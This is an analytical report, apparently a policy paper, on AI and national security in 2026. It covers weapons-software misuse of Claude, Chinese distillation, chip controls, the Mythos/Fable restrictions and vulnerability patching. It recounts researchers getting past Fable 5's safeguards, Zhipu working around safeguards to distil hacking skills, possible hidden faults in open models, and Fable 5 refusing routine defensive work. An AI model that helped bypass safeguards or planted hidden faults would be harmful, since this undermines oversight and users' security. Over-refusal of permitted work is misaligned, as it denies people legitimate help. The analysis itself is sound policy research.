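| Copying a model | Huge numbers of automated requests, or traces of stolen weights | A model that does clearly worse when its developer leaves out the copied material |
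| Downloading open weights | The model running on a state's own computers | Results the state couldn't get from its own models |
| Obtaining chips | Sales records, shipping records and inspections | A count of chips that is large next to what the country makes or buys legally |

Public evidence is mostly of the kind in the middle column.

### Weapons software written with Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report described six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One user in China had Claude draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for software to defend ships against torpedoes. Claude also criticised each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic thinks the user was connected to an arms manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy.

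Another user built 12 versions of a program for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and attack its air defences. Midway through, the user changed the program's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account information linked this person to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. In the third Chinese case, which involved no weapon design, a self-described editor of defence intelligence used Claude to gather public information about foreign microwave weapons and write briefings for senior officials.

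In Russia, a small team, probably freelancers, worked on software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. The team claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. In the other Russian case, someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for goods that European trade controls block.

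None of these cases shows a weapon in service. The torpedo proposal still needed a manufacturer's approval, then certification and trials. The drone team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Only the group in Yemen is known to have fired anything, and its rocket test apparently failed. Anthropic can see what people type to Claude but not what they build or test, so it could have missed a later success.

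The users already had expertise and hardware, and Claude mostly did work that programmers and clerks would otherwise have done. Nobody observed a similar team without AI, so the time saved is unknown. The drone team started in mid-May 2026 and was testing on hardware by the end of August, which is quick for a small group. Saving time on programming matters most when programming is what delays a project. A torpedo defence also needs sensors, launchers and sea trials, which faster programming does little to speed up.

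The Chinese and Russian users worked around Anthropic's ban on customers in their countries, although they could have used Chinese models openly. They presumably found Claude better for at least some of the work. But banning them had limited effect. The developer of the Taiwan program had also connected it to a model they were running on an internal network.

### Distillation and theft

Anthropic says that seven Chinese developers ran unauthorised campaigns to distil its models. It gives the number of exchanges for five of them, where an exchange is one request and Claude's answer.

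| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

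The totals cover different periods, so they aren't a fair ranking. For example, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. Outsiders can't check the counts, and these companies compete with Anthropic.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably worked for the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance data about a single person. Another thought it was using DeepSeek's model to handle data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. If Anthropic's account is right, copying Claude gave Chinese developers training data, but it also led these two customers to unknowingly send sensitive Chinese and Russian material to an American company.

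In September 2026 three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. This confirms Anthropic's account only if the agencies had evidence that didn't come from American developers.

Some Chinese distillation of American models is public knowledge. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Distillation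 isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of service.

American officials complained about distillation to Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called it a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

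Counting exchanges can't settle this dispute. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation improved models considerably with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Distillation could therefore explain much of their progress, but that doesn't mean it did. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the companies could do for their own models. AsiaOne notes that copying doesn't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily could end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation is thus a better explanation for staying a few months behind than for taking the lead.

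Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model at hacking, by the measure used in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This suggests that copying helped, though nobody has published how GLM-5.3 would have done without it.

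Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges hardly mention either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If this is right, a developer can't keep these abilities from a copier just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions. But Zhipu evidently thought hacking examples were worth a special effort, so general reasoning was probably not enough for its purposes.

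Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model instead of an imitation. *Before parity*, a commentary in China Books Review, says China is "undoubtedly" directing its intelligence services at Mythos, but offers no evidence. No theft had been confirmed by December 2025, which is only mildly reassuring because a thief who ran a stolen model only on government computers might leave little for outsiders to notice.

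### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most public estimates of the gap between China and the United States compare open-weight models with closed ones. This works as a rough guide because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry finds a wider gap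 in hacking, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a wider gap on tests whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in ability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 31 points | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 8 points | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 1.74 times | 4.4 months |
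| Barry | Hacking | – | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | – | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | – | 8–10 months |

Indexes use different units, so a 31-point gap on one can be smaller than an 8-point gap on another. Even on a single index, the gap in points may not be proportional to the gap in time, because the leading models improve in jumps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 45 points and 177 days behind the leader on Raschka's index. That is about one and a half times Kimi's gap in points and nearly twice Kimi's gap in time.

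A lag measured in days also grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

When a test has become too easy, a small gap in scores can hide a long delay between models. RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, calls such tests saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly everything right, so the scores bunch together however much the models differ. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, gives OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5 points on a set of older tests and DeepSeek's V3 94.1, though GPT-4o came out about seven months earlier.

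The same lag in months leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. For hacking, AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag would mean that the best closed models can complete hacking tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. This calculation is rough because Barry and AISI used different tests.

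Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely if their developers depend partly on learning from the models they are trying to match.

Chinese models probably trail further on secret questions than on public ones because developers can train on published tests, deliberately or by accident. The analysis measured both gaps at the same time, so the difference between them is informative even if both have since changed. A lag of three or four months therefore probably understates how far Chinese models trail on unfamiliar problems.

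Comparing open models with closed ones is an imperfect way to compare two countries. Amazon faces no export controls, yet its open model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's, so the gap partly reflects what companies choose to release openly. Raschka points out that developers in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

### Chips

The United States both loosened and tightened its rules on selling chips to China during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case. Exporters have to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security.

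In November the bureau tightened the rules for data centres abroad. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country, train a model over the internet and bring home only the weights. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, so there is little evidence yet of what it has achieved.

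The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is now well established. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips into the country (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged it. The statement is credible partly because it was awkward for his company. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and didn't know about the diversion (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia.

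Nobody has publicly established how many chips reached China this way. Much of the attention is on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating in 2024. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including the computer around it, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If one in 20 went to China, those 15,000 chips might help one developer for a while, but if half did, the 150,000 chips could support several big projects.

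Scarce chips also make distillation more attractive, so tighter chip controls give Chinese developers a stronger reason to copy American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that a Chinese team can put a hard, expensive question to an American model once and reuse the answer in training.

### Open weights in both directions

Developers can't see who runs their open-weight models, so public evidence of state use is patchy. Anthropic found one example only because the builder had also used Claude to help design the system, a surveillance tool for an intelligence service in Mali. It was designed to cover the country's three mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs entirely on local computers with local models, so closing the Claude account didn't stop it. Mali isn't a major rival of the United States, but a larger state could do the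 same.

The best model available for that purpose is now Chinese, and so Russia or Iran could use it whatever American companies decided to release.

American companies download Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) described prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models while the dispute over distillation continued. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want more American open models.

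Open models are attractive partly because they are cheaper. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on one widely used index and cost 60% as much.

This dependence is weaker than dependence on a Chinese online service, because China can't switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded, and the copy needn't send any data abroad. But training could have given the model hidden faults that are hard to find by inspecting the weights, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. And if Chinese developers stopped releasing new versions, American companies' products would gradually fall behind until they found a replacement. The chairs' examples show that companies have adopted the models, but they don't show that anyone has used them for sabotage or spying.

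### From better models to military power

Armed forces usually take years to choose, buy, test and learn to use new equipment. A lead of a few months in AI models can easily disappear in that time. Suppose one country has a new model four months before its rival but needs 36 months to put it into a weapon, while the rival needs 30. The rival's weapon is then ready two months sooner.

The lead matters more for tasks the model can do mostly by itself. An intelligence agency can start sorting intercepted messages soon after it gets a better model, and government hackers can use one without having to manufacture anything. AISI's Zero Energy results show how much hacking can change in a few months. A country that briefly had sole access to a much stronger model could find flaws in a rival's systems before the rival could find and fix them. War also shortens the delay for simple weapons. Small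 drones are cheap and armies lose them quickly, so new software can reach the front much sooner than it could reach a submarine.

The number of chips a country has may matter more than the quality of its best model. A country with slightly worse models but twice the computing power can run more copies, which helps with large amounts of routine work such as analysing satellite pictures. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise see the competition as one between industries, over chips, factories, talent and energy. On this view, a three-month lag on an index is a weak predictor of who would win a war.

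The evidence supports serious concern about hacking and intelligence, where a lead of months can matter, and much weaker concern about ships, missiles and aircraft. It includes no public case in which better AI clearly changed the military balance between the United States and China.

### The view from Beijing and other capitals

China may benefit from AI even without the best model. China Books Review suggests that if Beijing doubts it can keep the most advanced models under political control, it may put "good-enough AI" into equipment for its army and factories instead. The country that installs AI fastest would then have an advantage over the country that invents it.

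Many of the same facts look threatening from the Chinese side. Anthropic, an American company, decided who could use Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. Chinese users benefit when the makers of international software fix those flaws. But China has promoted its own software to depend less on America, and Chinese programmers would have to find the flaws in it without that model. According to the commentary, Beijing is likely to treat tighter chip controls as a breach of the understanding the two countries' presidents reached in October 2025. The commentary also argues that the further behind China believes it is, the stronger its incentive for sabotage. If so, the American lead is an example of Jervis's security dilemma.

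Dodge and Hochberg read China's motives differently. In July 2025 Beijing proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and they think Beijing's aim is to slow the leading country while China catches up and ignores the rules. Their main evidence is China's record on trade agreements. Self-interest could explain the proposal, since a country that is behind gains from limits on the leading one, but that doesn't mean China would cheat. Chinese officials could also reasonably object to rules that Washington and London had written. Neither article is direct evidence of what China's leaders think, since both are inferences from outside.

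Governments elsewhere worry about depending on either country. The November rule subjected Brazil and four Asian countries to extra American checks on chips they may want for their own hospitals, banks and universities. Dodge and Hochberg also describe a June 2026 letter from the US Commerce Department that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from public release. A foreign company with a product built on either model could have lost it through a decision in which its own government had no say. Switzerland has taken another approach. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

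## What restrictions and defences have achieved so far

Companies and governments can try to reduce these risks by restricting AI or by strengthening the defences around it. They can apply restrictions at six points, from the research that produces a model to its export.

| Point | What a restriction does there | Tried by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Slows or stops work on more capable models | Only indirectly, through controls on chips |
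| Training data | Leaves out material that teaches a dangerous skill | Yes, by Moonshot for an open-weight model |
| Publication | Delays or withholds details that would help attackers | Yes, routinely for software flaws |
| Release | Limits a new model to chosen users, or delays it for review | Yes, for several American models |
| User access | Blocks some requests, or checks who is asking | Yes, by several developers |
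| Export | Keeps a model from foreigners | Yes, for 18 days in June 2026 |

Leading developers have raised the idea of slowing research together, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that none of them thinks it could bring about a joint slowdown on its own.

### The Mythos restrictions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

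Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up a government review of new models with advanced hacking abilities. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser, David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The original draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signed version allows 30 days, and developers can decline to take part.

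On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release at this level of capability. A week later, on 9 June, it released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, but the short time between the statement and the release gave outsiders some reason to doubt that the safeguards were good enough.

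On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Mythos Preview. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Officials also held back OpenAI's newest model in June over similar fears.

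The Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, this gap in the safeguards added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in the Amazon report as nothing new. Officials were more worried that somebody would soon find a way to unlock the rest of the model's abilities.

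Anthropic trained a new classifier to get the model back on sale. It blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work, so the fix added to defenders' difficulties in order to block a method that gave attackers little help.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He and Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, both found it inconsistent to let companies sell advanced chips to China while keeping American models from allies. Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic, because in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over a Pentagon contract. OpenAI's model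 was also delayed, which counts against that explanation, although the pressure on OpenAI seems to have been less formal.

The government had a case for stopping access first and investigating afterwards. Anthropic had presented Mythos as too dangerous to release widely, and outsiders had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. The procedure is harder to defend, because the department didn't explain its concern in any detail in its letter, and Trump had made review voluntary only ten days earlier. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

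After the ban, developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking the government first. Officials had until 1 August to settle which models the review covers, but Leicht reports that the White House then refused to publish its framework, so outsiders can't tell what standard the government applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss dangerous models if developers stay away, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. Because the criteria concern hacking, the review might not cover a model whose main danger is biological.

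### What defenders repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, about six weeks into the programme. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired in total.

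Better figures are available for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May figures on a security mailing list.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
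|---|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported six or seven new flaws for every one that maintainers were known to have patched. Anthropic had also collected tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked.

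The backlog probably looks worse than it is. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude put 91.5% of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers in the two most serious classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's headline count of patches was about twice the number in its own detailed list.

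The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious for a similar reason. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Withholding details is normal until a flaw is patched, because publishing them would help attackers find it. But outsiders then have to take much of the programme's success on trust for months.

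Anthropic blames the slow repairs on a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Businesses that used a public Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Early access therefore helps organisations with paid programmers much more than it helps the volunteer projects they may depend on.

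Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders eventually catch up with attackers, counts a flaw as repaired once defenders find it. In 2026, AI made flaws in open-source software much easier to find but did far less to speed up repairs. An attacker with a similar AI model could find many of the same flaws before they were patched.

### Leaving hacking material out of training

An open-weight developer can't rely on classifiers or account bans, so before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot tried to weaken the model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

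Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

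Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability had grown steadily as Moonshot expanded its general training. The company traced this to security material scattered through ordinary data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming work. Without these cuts, the hacking score would have risen by about 57 points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

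The most likely reason for the small effect is that much of hacking is programming. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding what a program does and writing code that works, and training a model to repair software teaches it both skills. If that is right, a developer can't remove most of a model's hacking skill without making it worse at programming, which customers pay for.

Another possible reason is that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built on top of K3, kept what K3 had learned about hacking. The filter may also have missed some material. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train a model from scratch without any such data, which would be very expensive at this size.

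The scores may also understate the effect of the cuts, because each version had three attempts at every task. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That drop matters less to an attacker who can keep trying than to one who has a single attempt before an alarm goes off.

Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut Kimi would have beaten that score, but the released version reached 81%. The cuts may therefore have kept Moonshot from releasing an open model better at hacking than those already available, though 81% is still high. Leicht points out that the cuts may not last, because people who have a model's weights can train a missing skill back into it.

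Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service about 12 days before it planned to publish the weights. Governments can use such an interval to test a model while its developer can still change it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of the earlier Kimi K3, which had an 11-day interval. Neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to withhold the weights.

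China might do so itself. In October it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that search for flaws. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model like Kimi would count as such a tool. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

### Biology safeguards and their cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier detects such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company preferred to block too much at first rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months.

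In August, Anthropic narrowed its block on biology requests to Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests now go to the weaker model, Opus 5. Most of the benefit goes to patients, students and doctors, who can ask Fable 5 about test results, symptoms or treatment. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

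People with the best reasons to ask therefore lose the most from these restrictions. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom.

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. If 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 10,000 harmless requests. More than 99% of the requests it blocks would then be harmless.

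The same example shows why the 85% figure is weak evidence about safety. If the developer loosened the classifier so that it blocked 1,500 harmless requests instead of 10,000, the total number of blocked requests would fall by about 85% whether the classifier still caught 95 dangerous requests or only 50. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research, but did not publish how many the classifier missed.

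Evidence from real use is mixed. In the biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September, safeguards stopped or limited some of the work on viruses but little of the work on venoms and toxins. The users had Claude models of various strengths, so these cases don't measure how well Fable 5 refuses such requests.

Anthropic has also opened a verification programme for life scientists, who get less restrictive safeguards once it has checked them. This hinders honest researchers less, but it relies on judging people rather than requests. A check on someone's employer wouldn't have stopped the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

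### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight one without safeguards. In biology, the main examples are screening DNA orders and monitoring for new outbreaks.

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and asks a specialist to look at any close match. It also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason to want the DNA. Screening can stop someone from turning a computer design into physical material. But a customer turned away by one company can try another, so screening works best when the law requires every supplier to do it.

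The US government chose a milder approach in 2024, when it told researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. In July 2026 Leicht and Phillips-Robins still listed screening, pathogen surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment among the measures governments may need to set up. That suggests the United States had not yet built these defences on the scale they think necessary.

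Pathogen surveillance means looking for signs of disease before many patients reach hospital, for instance by testing sewage or samples from travellers. It gives doctors and officials more time to respond to an attack, but doesn't prevent one. If infections double every four days, when an outbreak is noticed 12 days earlier, an eighth as many people are infected. Many countries began testing sewage during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly for germs they already knew about. Recognising an engineered or unfamiliar germ is harder, because laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and work out what doesn't belong.

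Early warning does little good without tests, vaccines and protective equipment. These also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so governments could justify paying for them even if AI turned out to add little to the risk.

The comparable defence for software is coordinated patching. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users time to update, unless word leaks early, as it did with the PHP flaws in October 2026.

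Trump's June order also called for a national clearinghouse, due by 2 July, where agencies and companies could share information about flaws that AI finds. A week after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury, which was to lead the work, had not specifically asked for money to run it. More information wouldn't fix the backlog unless somebody also paid for people to write and install patches.

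### Bills in Congress

These American measures depend mostly on company policies and presidential orders, which companies or a later president can reverse. Congress could make them more durable, and several proposals would partly do so. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give outside evaluators a formal role in checking AI developers. A civil rights bill introduced in 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before they are used, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing.

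Congress had passed none of these bills by early August 2026, when Leicht was urging it to adopt the FRONTIER Act. In July, he and Phillips-Robins had thought a major AI law was unlikely that year. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Leicht wants a law soon, even if waiting would produce a better one. Until one passes, he argues, officials will keep adding restrictions in response to each new scare, and more decisions will move to intelligence agencies that work in secret. He also thinks laws written during a crisis tend to give presidents more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. However, a hurried law could fix in place a test or threshold that is out of date within a year.

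### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nobody knows what would have happened without these restrictions. No catastrophe followed either the limited release of Mythos Preview in April or the return of Fable 5 in July. Even if the annual chance of a catastrophic attack had been 2%, the chance of one during the 18 days of the ban would have been only about 0.1%, so June would probably have passed without one even if there had been no ban.

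Also, if attacks had risen or fallen that summer, nobody could have said whether the ban was responsible, because other things were affecting the risk at the same time. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was already public before the ban, Anthropic was strengthening its safeguards, and companies were patching their software, partly because the news had alarmed them.

Moonshot's comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment, because Moonshot trained two versions of one model and changed only the data. But it measured a test score rather than attacks. The count of patches is also limited as evidence, since a patched flaw matters only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it.

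A fairer test of early access would give it to some software projects at random and make similar ones wait. Researchers could then compare how many flaws attackers exploited in each group. Anthropic instead chose partners whose software mattered most. That was sensible for safety, but it makes comparison difficult because many of them had large security teams and would have repaired their software faster anyway. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, and it had offered them to about 200 organisations by June. Most would have had to wait regardless, so choosing at random among less critical projects need not slow anyone down.

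## Whether these risks justify restricting capability research

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast AI advances once AI systems do much of the research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

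Their main worry was that AI systems might soon design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Whether hacking, weapons and help to rival states also justify slowing down is a separate question. Most of the restrictions tried so far limit who can use a finished model, whereas a restriction on capability research would delay the model itself. The security argument for such a restriction has four premises:

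1. Further research will produce models that make mass harm more likely.
2. Safeguards and defences will not keep pace with those models.
3. A restriction would keep the models away from attackers for long enough to be useful.
4. The restriction would cost less than the harm it prevented.

### Whether new models make mass harm more likely

The evidence from hacking supports this premise best. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched later the same year, succeeded every time. The evidence in biology is more mixed, since models do much better on written tests than novices do in a laboratory with a model's help. Better models also help a rival state's hackers and intelligence analysts, but no public evidence shows that this has changed the military balance.

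A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that mass harm has become much more likely. Few people want to kill on a large scale, criminals mostly want money, and AI-aided attacks have so far caused theft and disruption rather than mass deaths. Supporters of a restriction can answer that the premise requires only higher odds, and that a few years without mass deaths can't rule out a rare disaster. But neither point shows how much higher the odds are, and whether a restriction would do more good than harm depends on the size of that increase.

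Restricting only the dangerous research would probably do little to prevent hacking, because Moonshot found that hacking skill grew out of general work on programming. Targeted limits are more feasible in biology, where researchers build specialised design tools from genetic and protein data that most other AI systems don't need. A government could limit some of those projects and leave most AI research alone.

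### Whether defences can keep up

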